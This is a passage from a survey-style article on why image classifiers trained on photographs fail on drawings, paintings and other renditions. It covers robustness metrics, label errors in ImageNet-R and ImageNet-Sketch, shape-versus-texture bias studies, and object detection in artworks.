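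A sketch prompt uses the same sentence for every class, so it doesn't reveal the answer. But it may help a model use what it learned from captioned sketches, so the result is weaker evidence that the model transferred knowledge from photographs. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) used a more neutral method for DomainNet. It added clipart, infograph and quickdraw templates to OpenAI's list, which already covered paintings and sketches, and averaged the embeddings from all the templates, so the model compared images from every domain with the same embeddings.

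Choosing templates by their results on the test set is riskier. Volkov and colleagues calculated that picking the best template for each class would raise SigLIP 2's accuracy to almost 90%, but part of that gain would come from matching errors in the labels. For the "polecat" class, for example, the origami template had 84% accuracy and the next best had 52%, even though the class contains no origami and only 32% of its images have the correct label.

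### Gaps and effective robustness

The simplest way to compare photographs with renditions is to subtract one error rate from the other. Hendrycks and colleagues reported the following top-1 error rates, among others:

| Model | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-R | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.9% | 63.9% | 56.0 |
| ResNet-152, a larger version | 6.8% | 58.7% | 51.9 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% | 45.2 |
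| ResNet-50 with adversarial training | 25.1% | 68.6% | 43.5 |

DeepAugment and AugMix add distorted copies of photographs to the training set. Adversarial training uses photographs with tiny changes designed to make the model misclassify them.

A model can have a small gap between its accuracy on photographs and on renditions because it does poorly on both. Random guessing, for example, would have no gap. The adversarially trained model has the smallest gap in the comparison, but it makes more mistakes than the ordinary ResNet-50 on both test sets. Its gap is smaller because its accuracy is 17.2 points lower on photographs and only 4.7 points lower on renditions.

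Taori and colleagues proposed a better measure, effective robustness. It is based on the observation that models with higher accuracy on ordinary photographs usually have higher accuracy on shifted test sets too, so an improvement on the shifted set may not require any special explanation. They define the effective robustness of a model *f* as

ρ(*f*) = acc₂(*f*) − β(acc₁(*f*)),

where acc₁ is its accuracy on ordinary test images, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted set, and β is the shifted accuracy one would expect from acc₁. They estimate β by fitting a line to the results of standard models that nobody has tried to make robust.

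The error rates above allow a rough estimate of effective robustness. ResNet-50 has 92.1% accuracy on photographs and 36.1% on renditions, and ResNet-152 has 93.2% and 41.3%. A line through these two results rises by about 4.7 percentage points on renditions for every point on photographs. The model with DeepAugment and AugMix has 92.0% accuracy on photographs, and the line predicts 35.6% on renditions. Its actual accuracy is 46.8%, so its effective robustness is about 11 points. A reliable estimate needs many more standard models, and Taori and colleagues used 78.

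The same line fails badly for the adversarially trained model. The model has 74.9% accuracy on photographs, for which the line predicts an impossible −45% on renditions. Taori and colleagues avoid this problem by first converting each accuracy *p* to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which keeps predictions between 0% and 100%. This changes the prediction to about 8%. The model's actual accuracy is 31.4%, so its effective robustness would be about 23 points. However, two models with similar accuracy are a very weak basis for a prediction about a model whose accuracy is so far from theirs.

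High effective robustness can therefore be just as misleading as a small gap, so Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, which is a model's accuracy on the shifted set after the intervention minus its accuracy before. This is 31.4 − 36.1 = −4.7 points for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 and +10.7 points for DeepAugment and AugMix. A useful method should be positive on both measures.

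Taori and colleagues found the same conflict on a test that uses neighboring video frames. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50 versions had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points.

### How many labels are wrong?

All these comparisons assume that a perfect model would do about equally well on both test sets, which is true only if the labels are similarly reliable.

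*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on the photographs. Seven trained annotators relabeled the whole ImageNet validation set, with suggestions from AI models, and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. That 12% includes the 3.8% of images that show no object from any ImageNet class.

I know of no comparable relabeling of renditions.

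*Hard or Mislabeled?* likewise reports that no independent relabeling exists for the sketches it examined. Volkov and colleagues did estimate a minimum number of wrong labels in both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. They used GPT-5.4 and a version of SigLIP 2, two models that tend to make different mistakes.

They first selected the images on which the two models agreed. In ImageNet-Sketch, there were 33,120 of these, and the models' shared answer contradicted the label in 13.38% of cases. Some of these contradictions must be the models' fault. On ImageNet photographs with corrected labels, the shared answer was wrong 4.74% of the time, so the researchers subtracted this rate and attributed the rest to wrong labels:

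(13.38% − 4.74%) × 33,120 ≈ 2,861 images.

That is 5.6% of ImageNet-Sketch. The same calculation gives 456 images, or 1.5%, for ImageNet-R. ImageNet-R had a second round of checks by graduate students and has fewer easily confused classes, which is consistent with its lower rate.

The method assumes that the two models make shared mistakes equally often on renditions and on photographs, which is doubtful. In the relabeled validation set, Volkov and colleagues marked objects that appear as toys, drawings or other depictions, and all ten models they tested were less accurate on these images. If shared mistakes were two percentage points more common on ImageNet-R than on photographs, they would account for the entire estimate of 456. The estimate for ImageNet-Sketch is more robust, because only a difference of 8.6 points would account for it. The images on which the models disagreed could also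 contain many more wrong labels.

*Hard or Mislabeled?*, the November 2026 audit of ImageNet-Hard, reports a much higher figure. Two AI models judged 275 images, of which 180 came from ImageNet-Sketch and most of the others from ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects. Both models judged 30.5% of the images mislabeled. A human annotator who didn't see the models' verdicts was able to decide on 96 sketches and found 34% of them mislabeled.

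These rates don't apply to ImageNet-Sketch as a whole, because ImageNet-Hard contains only images that a CLIP model misclassified in all 324 crops. Among the ImageNet photographs in ImageNet-Hard, 32% had no correct label, almost three times the 11.1% that the audit found in the full validation set. If selection had the same effect on sketches, about 12% of ImageNet-Sketch would be mislabeled, but the size of that effect is unknown. The audit provides almost no evidence about ImageNet-R, which supplied only eight of the images.

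DomainNet's quickdraw images have a different problem, because players were given a label and then tried to draw it. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* notes that such drawings may be "incomplete or may not match the label". For example, if a player runs out of time, an image labeled "lighthouse" can consist of only two lines.

Wrong labels can also reverse a conclusion about robustness. When the November 2026 audit corrected the answers for its sample of ImageNet-Hard, the average effective robustness of 22 zero-shot models rose from −3.7 to +2.1 points. Some corrections came from the AI judges, which chose among options that a model of the same type had helped to suggest. With human corrections, which were available only for the ImageNet photographs, the average stayed negative, rising from −12.5 to −8.4.

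## Why do classifiers trained on photographs fail on drawings and paintings?

The best-known explanation is that these classifiers identify objects mainly by texture, which artists replace or leave out. Later experiments suggest that texture is only part of the reason. Older networks also depend on small contour details, which drawings simplify, and they do badly on line drawings even when the outline is accurate.

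### The cue-conflict test

Most of the classifiers in these experiments are convolutional neural networks. They apply small filters across an image and combine the results over many layers, so that later layers cover larger areas. Many researchers assumed that the early layers respond to edges and the later ones to the shapes of whole objects. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether the networks instead mostly use texture. They define texture as a pattern with the same statistics throughout, such as fur, and shape as the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form.

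In Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*, Geirhos explains that the team suspected texture because adding noise to an image distorts its local structure very quickly but leaves the object's shape more or less intact for a long time.

The researchers first tried removing texture by turning 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds into black silhouettes and into edge maps, which are line drawings that a program derives from a photograph. Four networks trained on ImageNet did much worse than people on the silhouettes, and the gap was even wider on the edge maps. But these pictures look unlike anything in the training set, so the networks may have failed because of that unfamiliarity rather than the missing texture.

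Geirhos and colleagues therefore designed a test in which every image has both a shape and a texture, but the two belong to different objects:

1. They collected photographs of objects and of textures in 16 everyday categories, such as cat, elephant, bottle and airplane. The elephant textures were patches of skin. For objects such as bottles, which have no typical surface, they used pictures of many bottles side by side. They kept only images that all four networks classified correctly.
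2. They combined the two kinds of image with style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the local patterns of another. One of the results has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. They made five images for each of the 256 pairings of shape and texture, or 1,280 in total. In 80 of these the two categories were the same, which leaves 1,200 with a conflict.
3. Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise. They then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions said that there was no right answer.
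4. The networks classified the same images, and the researchers mapped ImageNet's 1,000 classes to the 16 categories.

For the cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64%. The next most probable labels were a lemur and a black swan.

The test's main result is a number called shape bias. If *S* is the number of images for which the answer matches the shape and *T* the number for which it matches the texture, then

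shape bias = *S* / (*S* + *T*).

Suppose a network's answer matches the shape in 200 of the 1,200 images, the texture in 600 and neither in 400. Its shape bias is 200 / 800, or 25%. Answers that match neither don't count, so a network that matched the shape in 30 images and the texture in none would have a shape bias of 100%, even though it missed the shape in 97.5% of the images. Shape bias therefore measures how often a network's answer matches the shape when it matches either the shape or the texture, not how well the network recognizes shapes.

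| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

Other participants still leaned towards the shape when the researchers told them to ignore it and click on the texture. A network trained on Open Images, another large photo collection, had a similar preference for texture, so the preference isn't specific to ImageNet. It isn't fixed by the architecture either, since ResNet-50's shape bias rose to 81% when the researchers trained it on photographs repainted in the styles of paintings.

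### How far small patches can go

A network can rely on texture alone only if small patches of a photograph are enough to identify the object. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, found that they often are. Their network, BagNet, is a modified ResNet-50 that looks at small square patches one at a time. It scores each patch for evidence of each of the 1,000 classes, averages the scores over the whole image, and picks the class with the highest average. The average doesn't depend on where the patches are, so BagNet has no information about how the parts of an object fit together.

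The images are 224 pixels wide. With patches of 17 × 17 pixels, BagNet's first five choices included the correct class for 80.5% of the ImageNet validation images, about the same as for AlexNet. With patches of 33 × 33 pixels, the figure was 87.6%, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

Some of the patches that BagNet relied on don't show the object. It often recognized the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers like to hold up their catch for the camera. A painting of a tench in a pond would lack this cue, however accurately the artist painted the fish.

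BagNet shows that a classifier can do well on ImageNet without using the arrangement of parts, but ordinary networks might still use it. Brendel and Bethge tested this by giving VGG-16 images with intact local patterns but a scrambled overall layout. People found these images much harder to recognize, while VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. Deeper networks such as ResNet-152 behaved less like BagNet. Covering a few small patches affected them less, and their response to one part of an image depended more on the other parts.

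A result from Geirhos and colleagues also suggests that ResNet-50 uses larger structures than BagNet can. They trained both networks only on ordinary photographs, then tested them on photographs repainted in the styles of paintings. ResNet-50's top five predictions included the correct class for 16.4% of the images, while BagNet's included it for only 4.2%, even with the largest patches.

Local features can be small pieces of shape as well as texture. A patch of 33 × 33 pixels can contain an eye or a beak, and BagNet recognized flamingos mainly by their beaks.

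### Local and global shape

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, tested small pieces of shape separately from the shape of the whole object. They used six black silhouettes, including a camel, a hammer and a violin, for which VGG-19 had placed the right answer among its first five choices. They made two versions of each silhouette. In one, they rearranged the parts, which destroyed the overall shape but kept most of the local curves. In the other, they kept the overall shape but gave it a sawtooth outline.

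| | VGG-19, correct class in first five choices | People, one-second view |
|---|---|---|
| Original silhouettes | 6 of 6 | 97% |
| Rearranged parts | 5 of 6 | 23% |
| Jagged outline | 0 of 6 | 92% |

The 97% for people includes other unaltered silhouettes. VGG-19's answers for the jagged silhouettes included poodles and other curly-haired dogs, presumably because the points along the outline looked like fur. Baker and colleagues conclude that the network uses local features of a contour but not how they fit together.

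The researchers used only six images, which they chose because VGG-19 had recognized the originals. Rearranging the parts also cut the probability of the correct class by more than half on average. Even so, people and the network differed so sharply, and in opposite directions, that chance is an unlikely explanation.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) that the cue-conflict test doesn't measure how much a network depends on a cue, because a network may follow the more conspicuous of two conflicting cues without depending on it in ordinary images. To measure dependence, they removed one cue at a time and recorded the remaining accuracy.

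They chose 50 photographs for each of 16 categories, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with the most confidence, and altered them in four ways:

- **Global shape:** they cut the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the tiles.
- **Local shape:** they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid, whose tiles are about 37 pixels wide.
- **Texture:** they applied a filter that smooths fine detail but mostly keeps strong edges.
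- **Color:** they converted the image to gray.

Twenty people took part, and each saw only one version of any photograph, for 200 milliseconds. They chose from a list of category names instead of icons and could also answer "not clear". The table shows accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| | Global shape removed | Local shape removed | Texture smoothed | Color removed |
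|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

With basic training, ResNet-50 kept almost 80% of its accuracy when fine texture was removed, but only 28% when small tiles of the image were shuffled. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape. This fits Baker and colleagues' finding that VGG-19 could still recognize objects when their parts were rearranged, but not when their contours were altered.

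ConvNeXt V2, a newer convolutional network, and the vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of an image from its first layer, both depended on local shape much less than the basic ResNet-50 did. CLIP came closest to people. Modern training alone also reduced this dependence, raising ResNet-50's score with small tiles from 28% to 62%. A newer architecture doesn't always help, since EfficientNet scored only 24%.

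The modern training methods may also have given some networks practice with this kind of damage. For example, the modern ResNet-50 was trained partly on images in which a rectangle from one photograph replaced part of another. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such similarities could affect the results.

The experiment probably overstates the importance of shape relative to texture, because it altered shape more severely. The researchers measured that shuffling the small tiles preserved only 18% of the shape, while a smoothing filter nearly identical to the one in the experiment preserved about 52% of the texture. A network that depended equally on both cues would therefore lose more accuracy from the shuffling.

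Shuffling also adds straight edges where the tiles meet. To test the effect of these edges, Burgert and colleagues drew the grid lines of a shuffled image over the original, without moving any tiles. With an 8 × 8 grid, the lines alone reduced the basic ResNet-50 to 54% of its original accuracy, and shuffling reduced it to 7%. The lines could account for about half of the loss, although they also interrupt some of the object's contours. They accounted for much less of the loss in ConvNeXt V2, which kept 91% of its original accuracy with the lines added and 35% after shuffling.

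Texture also matters more when a network has to make finer distinctions. When the researchers repeated the test with all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a ResNet-50 kept an average of 62% of its accuracy after smoothing, compared with about 80% for the 16 broad categories. Shuffling the small tiles still reduced accuracy more, to 24% of the original. A network can probably tell from the outline alone that a picture shows a dog, but it may need the coat to identify the breed.

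### What the cue-conflict test can show

Burgert and colleagues also criticize the images and procedure of the cue-conflict test. They first object that the texture images contain more than texture. The "bottle texture" shows many bottles, each with its own outline, and style transfer can carry parts of these outlines into the new image along with the colors. A network that answers "bottle" may therefore have recognized the shape of a small bottle. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives further examples in which the supposed texture cue is really a shape.

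They also object that style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so the texture covers a much larger area than the shape. Two earlier results support this objection. In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues filled silhouettes with texture and left the background white, and the networks' preference for texture was weaker. Baker and colleagues tested VGG-19 on 40 similar silhouettes, such as a teapot with the surface of a golf ball. The network gave the texture's class a higher probability than the shape's class for 23 of them, and the reverse for 17. It favored texture for 17 of the 20 animals but shape for 14 of the 20 manufactured objects. Its overall preference for texture was much weaker than VGG-16's shape bias of 17% would suggest, although the networks and the scoring differed slightly.

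The third objection is that people answered by clicking on icons that resembled silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape. The icons probably don't explain much of their 95.9% shape bias, especially since people found it hard to ignore shape even when told to. But none of these studies repeated the cue-conflict test with written category names, so the size of the icons' effect is unknown.

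The cue-conflict test shows that the surface pattern of a picture can override an outline that people recognize easily. This matters when a rendition's material is misleading, as with an embroidered cat or a glass elephant. Baker and colleagues tested VGG-19 on 20 photographs of glass figurines, and its first choice was wrong every time. It labeled a goose "web site" and an otter "oxygen mask".

The test is less informative about pencil sketches, which have hardly any texture to compete with the shape. Recognizing a sketch depends on how well a network does when a cue is absent, which is closer to what Burgert and colleagues measured. Their results don't directly apply to sketches either, because they tested smoothed and gray photographs rather than drawings.

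### Does shape bias predict accuracy on renditions?

If texture bias were the main reason for failure, networks with a higher shape bias should do better on renditions. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, tested this with 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in training method. All of them had trained only on ImageNet images or altered copies of those images. The table shows five of the networks.

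| Training | Shape bias | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 21% | 76.2% | 36.2% | 24.1% |
| Newer method from the TorchVision library | 17% | 80.3% | 41.6% | 28.4% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 52% | 75.8% | 46.8% | 32.6% |
| Repainted photographs only | 81% | 60.2% | 40.2% | 30.1% |
| Strong adversarial training | 72% | 54.5% | 34.8% | 18.6% |

The network with the highest shape bias in the table beat the original by only 4 points on ImageNet-R. The TorchVision network beat the original by more than 5 points, even though its shape bias was lower. The adversarially trained network had more than three times the original's shape bias but did worse on both rendition tests.

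Over the whole collection, the relationship between shape bias and accuracy on renditions depended on the type of training. Among adversarially trained networks, accuracy rose with shape bias up to around 50% and then fell. Among the others, Gavrikov and Keuper found a moderate positive correlation. But their measure of accuracy averages results on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and a third test of repainted photographs. The network trained only on repainted photographs scored 91% on this third test, compared with 37% for the original network, so the average reflects familiarity with such images as well as skill with real drawings.

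Shape bias is therefore a poor guide to how a network will do on renditions, because it doesn't measure how often the network gets neither cue right, and because many training methods that change shape bias also change overall accuracy. Across the 48 networks, a higher shape bias went with lower accuracy on ordinary photographs, and a network that often misclassifies photographs of dogs has learned little that applies to drawings of them. A moderate shape bias may still help, but a correlation can't show whether it causes the improvement.

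### Texture, color or shape?

A drawing can lack texture, color and shading, and it can distort or simplify the object's shape. Ordinary test sets mix these changes, so the best evidence on each one's effect comes from experiments that hold some of them constant.

Missing texture clearly causes some of the failures. Smoothing a photograph keeps its colors and most of its contours, but the basic ResNet-50 still lost a fifth of its accuracy on broad categories, and more on fine ones, when photographs were smoothed. Drawings have even less texture than smoothed photographs, so the full effect is probably larger. But networks don't need texture for every object. When Baker and colleagues tested VGG-19 on 40 plain black silhouettes, its top five choices included the correct class for 20 of them.

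Losing color matters little when the rest of the photograph is intact. The basic ResNet-50 kept 92% of its accuracy on gray photographs, and Geirhos and colleagues found no clear loss. Color seems to matter more in drawings, which have fewer other cues. Baker and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck, in which networks recognized 80% to 90% of a set of colored drawings. Accuracy fell to about 70% without color and to about 40% with silhouettes of the same drawings. The second drop can't be attributed to lost shading alone, because a silhouette also lacks the lines inside the object, such as an eye or the edge of a wing.

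The wrong color can also cause errors. When Baker and colleagues changed their silhouettes from black to red, the number VGG-19 recognized fell from 20 to 9. It had recognized the black cannon, but its top five labels for the red one included "fire engine" and not "cannon". Cartoons with arbitrary colors could cause similar mistakes.

Networks can fail even when an object's shape isn't distorted, as they did on the silhouettes and edge maps that Geirhos and colleagues made from photographs, which had accurate outlines. Distortion can make recognition worse, as the jagged silhouettes show, and simplification has a similar effect. People easily recognized one of Baker and colleagues' silhouettes, a bear drawn mostly with straight lines, but VGG-19's first five choices included "warplane" and "studio couch". Exaggerated proportions may cause fewer errors, since VGG-19 still recognized most of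 the objects with misplaced parts, but none of these experiments tested caricatures.

One comparison doesn't fit any of the three causes. Baker and colleagues traced the outlines of their 40 silhouettes and tested VGG-19 on them. The shapes were the same, and neither version had any texture, color or shading, yet VGG-19 recognized 20 of the silhouettes and only 3 of the outlines.

The likely reason networks recognize silhouettes better than outlines is that a black silhouette resembles a photograph of an object against a bright sky, while an outline resembles a white surface with thin lines on it. VGG-19's first or second choice was "envelope" for 14 of 40 outline drawings in a separate set, and Rusak and colleagues found that the same wrong answer was common for sketches. Baker and colleagues suggest that the network cannot tell that a closed line marks the edge of an object. This supports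 Geirhos and colleagues' original worry that networks fail on line drawings partly because the medium is unfamiliar.

Many paintings avoid some of these problems because they keep the object's colors, shading and proportions, although brushstrokes alter the fine details of its contours. This may be why ResNet-50 did better on ImageNet-D's paintings than on its sketches. The domains also differ in which objects they contain and how clearly those objects appear, so not all of the difference is due to the medium.

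## Can machines recognize objects in works of art?

Programs can find many common objects in fairly realistic paintings, even after training only on photographs. They do much worse with abstract figures, small details and crowded scenes. Religious art adds another difficulty, because a program can recognize a woman and a jar without using the jar to identify her as Mary Magdalene.

### The cross-depiction problem

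The cross-depiction problem is the problem of recognizing an object in any medium. Hall, Cai and colleagues (2015), in *Cross-depiction problem*, introduce it with a story about children who easily recognized a real giraffe at the zoo after seeing a simple drawing of one. *The Cross-Depiction Problem*, a companion paper, gives the example of a train, which people recognize in a photograph, in the blur of a Turner painting and in the silhouette on a British road sign. Both papers argue that a program has to find what the depictions have in common, because the number of possible styles is unlimited and it can't learn each one separately.

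Classifying artistic style is nearly the opposite of the cross-depiction problem. A program that sorts paintings by movement should give the same label to a haystack and a bridge by Monet, and it can rely on brushwork and color. Recognizing objects across styles instead requires grouping Monet's bridge with a Cubist one.

### Appearance and arrangement on Photo-Art-50

Hall and colleagues compared recognition methods on Photo-Art-50, which has 50 classes with 90 to 138 images each, about half of them photographs and half artworks. The artworks came from searches such as "horse cartoon" and "horse child drawing". In each trial the researchers trained a method on 30 images per class and tested it on the rest. The methods differ in how much they record about where things are:

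- A bag of words counts how often each of 1,000 typical small patches occurs in an image and in large sections of it. The patches can be described in several ways, including SIFT and HOG, which both summarize the directions of edges.
- Fisher vectors are a more detailed statistical summary of the same kind of patches.
- A deformable parts model describes an object as a whole plus eight parts. Each part has an expected position, and a match loses points if the part is somewhere else.
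- A multi-labeled graph also has eight parts, but it models the distance between every pair of them. It stores two versions of each part's appearance, to allow for both photographs and art.
- The convolutional network had already trained on ImageNet, and the researchers added a simple classifier for the 50 classes.

The table shows the percentage of images that each method classified correctly, averaged over five trials.

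| Method | Photos, tested on photos | Art, tested on art | Photos, tested on art |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words (SIFT) | 84 | 74 | 44 |
| Bag of words (HOG) | 72 | 55 | 29 |
| Fisher vectors | 87 | 77 | 47 |
| Deformable parts model (HOG) | 88 | 83 | 68 |
| Convolutional network | 97 | 89 | 73 |
| Multi-labeled graph | 85 | 89 | 83 |

The methods that model the arrangement of parts had a smaller drop in performance from photographs to art. The most informative comparison is between the bag of words with HOG and the parts model, because both describe small patches in the same way. The bag of words lost 43 points, and the parts model lost 20.

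Most methods did worse on the artworks even after training on art, so the training images explain only part of each drop. The last two columns separate the two effects. Training on photographs instead of art lowered performance by 30 points for the bag of words with SIFT, 16 for the convolutional network, 15 for the parts model and 6 for the graph. By this measure the network was about as robust as the parts model, although it was not designed to track the positions of parts.

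The graph was an exception to the general fall in performance only in classification, though Hall and colleagues call it the single exception. When *The Cross-Depiction Problem* tested whether the methods could also locate the objects, the graph's score fell from 89 on photographs to 71 on art, slightly below the parts model's 73.

Arrangement isn't enough on its own either. In a smaller experiment, Hall and colleagues trained a model on photographs, using how the parts were connected but not what they looked like. It recognized only about 20% of artworks. Another model, which labeled the parts with simple shapes such as circles and squares, recognized 63% to 64%. This was no worse than its results within a single medium, though it had a few more training images in the cross-medium test.

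### When the medium matters more than the object

To explain the failures, Hall and colleagues suggest that a photograph and a painting of one object can differ more than photographs of two different objects. If x and y are two classes, and P and A stand for photographs and art, the hypothesis is that

d(x_P, x_A) > d(x_P, y_P),

where d is a measure of distance. They tested it by reducing the pixels of every image in Photo-Art-50 to four numbers that captured most of the variation, then averaging these numbers for the photographs and the artworks in each class. In 67% of comparisons, the two averages for the same class were further apart than the averages for two different classes in the same medium. If changing the medium and changing the class had equally large effects, one would expect about 50%.

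This evidence is modest, and it concerns raw pixels rather than the features of a trained network. Four numbers per image probably capture little more than broad patterns of light and dark, such as a white background. *The Cross-Depiction Problem* also states that artworks vary about 1,000 times as much as photographs, but its figures show the reverse.

A large distance between a painting and the training photographs doesn't have to cause an error. A painted horse may be far from every photograph and still be closer to the horses than to the bicycles. The classifier fails only if the change of medium moves the image closer to the wrong class than to the right one. Boulton and Hall (2019) argue in *Artistic Domain Generalisation Methods are Limited by their Deep Representations* that the main obstacle is the features, which depend too much on texture, and that better rules for separating the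 classes won't overcome it.

### Searching 210,000 paintings

*In Search of Art* (Crowley and Zisserman, 2015) describes a search engine for 210,000 oil paintings from the online collection *Your Paintings*. When a user types the name of an object, the program downloads up to 200 photographs of it from Google, trains a classifier on them and ranks all the paintings. This takes about seven seconds. The researchers restricted the search to photographs because the other results were mostly clip art, which looked even less like oil paintings than photographs did.

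Classifiers trained on photographs were tested on 8,629 paintings, which they ranked for each of ten kinds of object, such as boats, dogs and chairs. Rankings were scored by average precision, which is 100% if every painting that contains the object ranks above every painting that doesn't. The classifiers scored 37% with Fisher vectors and 54% with features from a convolutional network. Nearly doubling the number of training photographs made almost no difference.

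*The Art of Detection* (Crowley and Zisserman, 2016) compared training on photographs with training on paintings. With a newer network, the photo-trained classifiers had an average precision of 62.3% and the painting-trained ones 75.0%. The gap was much smaller among the 50 top-ranked paintings, of which 93.4% were correct after training on photographs and 98.0% after training on paintings.

Part of the 12.7-point gap comes from differences in the objects shown rather than the change of medium. Photographs of aeroplanes usually show modern jets, while the paintings often show Spitfires and other old aircraft. Classifiers trained on 87 paintings of aeroplanes did better than classifiers trained on 670 photographs. Chairs and tables had some of the largest gaps, and furniture in old paintings also differs in design from furniture in recent photographs. A classifier could fail on a photograph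 of a Spitfire or an antique chair for the same reason.

The size of an object within the picture also matters. Sheep in photographs tend to be large and close to the camera, but in landscape paintings they are often specks on a hillside. A classifier that processed the whole picture had an average precision of 48.7% for painted sheep when trained on photographs, compared with 68.8% when trained on paintings. Crowley and Zisserman then tried a detector, a program that examines many regions of an image and draws a box around each object it finds. The detector was also trained on photographs but reached 70.6%, so it could evidently recognize painted sheep well once it examined a small enough region.

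Looking at regions leaves out the surroundings, which often help to identify an object. The detector classified a dragonfly above a table of fruit as an aeroplane, and it scored only 32.8% for chairs. Combining its scores with those of the whole-image classifier raised the average over all ten classes to 68.5%, which closes about half of the gap. But the comparison favors the photo-trained system, because the painting-trained classifiers were not combined with a detector.

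### Locating people

People-Art tests detectors on a single class, people, in 43 styles. Forty-one are art movements from the website WikiArt, and the other two are cartoons and photographs. A detection counts as correct if the area shared by the predicted and labeled boxes is at least half of the total area they cover. Average precision measures how well the detector ranks correct boxes above false ones and how many people it finds.

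In *Detecting People in Artwork with CNNs*, Westlake, Cai and Hall (2016) found that the same detector scored 43% on People-Art after training on photographs and 59% after training on the artworks in People-Art. Many of the remaining errors were boxes that covered several people at once or cut off someone's limbs. The detector also mistook other mammals for people.

Westlake and colleagues then tested whether the detector used the arrangement of a figure's parts. They removed the information about where in a region each feature occurred, and the art-trained version's score fell from 59% to 40%. They take this to support the idea that structure stays the same across styles. But a detector also needs the positions of the head and feet to draw an accurate box, so the drop doesn't show how much recognition itself depends on structure. They didn't repeat the test on photographs, where the effect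 might have been just as large.

Training on more art doesn't help equally with every style. On a separate set of Picasso paintings, the detectors trained on People-Art scored about 44%, while YOLO, a detector with a different design, scored 53% after training only on photographs.

### A detector trained on restyled photographs

Drawing boxes around thousands of painted people is slow. Kadish, Risi and Løvlie (2021) avoided it in *Improving Object Detection in Art Images Using Only Style Transfer* by starting with COCO, a large collection of photographs that already has boxes around the objects. They repainted 58,672 of the photographs in the styles of various paintings. The boxes remained valid because the people stayed in the same places. A detector trained on these images scored 68% on People-Art, a collection of labeled artworks, without training on any of them. The best earlier detectors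 scored 58%.

The restyling may not explain the whole 10-point gain. Kadish and colleagues also used a newer detector with a deeper network and trained it on almost 240,000 labeled people, compared with about 2,400 in the People-Art images available for training. They don't report how the same detector performs when trained on the original photographs. The test paintings' styles may also not have been new to the detector. Most of the paintings used for restyling came from WikiArt, as did most of People-Art, so some test paintings could have been used as style sources.

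The detector often missed abstract figures, including stick figures. This fits the way style transfer works, since the technique changes colors and textures but leaves shapes almost untouched. The detector also placed boxes badly in crowded scenes and did poorly on a Japanese print. Kadish and colleagues suspect it struggled with the print because WikiArt favors European and North American artists.

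Later detectors have done better by training on real art. A results table from HyperAI lists a score of 78% for a detector trained on both People-Art and PoPArt, a collection of artworks with labeled human poses.

### Paintings, handmade objects, cartoons, tattoos and sketches

*COCO-O* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) extended this kind of test to the 80 classes of COCO. Its 6,782 images cover six domains, of which five are renditions and one is photographs taken in bad weather. The table shows the results for Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, trained on COCO photographs with each of two networks for extracting features. The scores are lower than those for People-Art partly because they average over stricter requirements for the overlap between boxes.

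| Test images | With ResNet-50 | With PVTv2, a newer transformer |
|---|---|---|
| COCO photographs | 37.4 | 45.6 |
| Paintings | 23.3 | 35.9 |
| Handmade objects | 16.3 | 24.0 |
| Cartoons | 13.9 | 22.1 |
| Tattoos | 10.1 | 13.0 |
| Sketches | 9.8 | 16.3 |

Paintings were the easiest of the five, probably because most of those in COCO-O are fairly realistic watercolors. Handmade objects, such as toys, origami and sculptures, were harder, although they appear in ordinary photographs with real light and shadow. Unfamiliar materials and simplified proportions can evidently make objects harder to recognize than brushstrokes do.

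The newer network improved object recognition least in tattoos. Mao and colleagues point out that the body's curves distort the drawing and that some tattoos are entirely black. Crowding can't explain the smaller improvement, since the tattoo images average 1.6 labeled objects, compared with 5.1 in the paintings.

COCO-O also includes the comparison missing from the People-Art experiment. Adding restyled photographs to the ResNet-50 version's training data raised its average score across all six domains from 16.4 to 20.4, but lowered its score on ordinary photographs by 0.7. So the restyling itself seems to help, though the detector still did much worse on COCO-O than on COCO. The most accurate detectors in the study had trained on far more data, and Mao and colleagues warn that this data may have included images like those in the test.

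### Saints and their attributes

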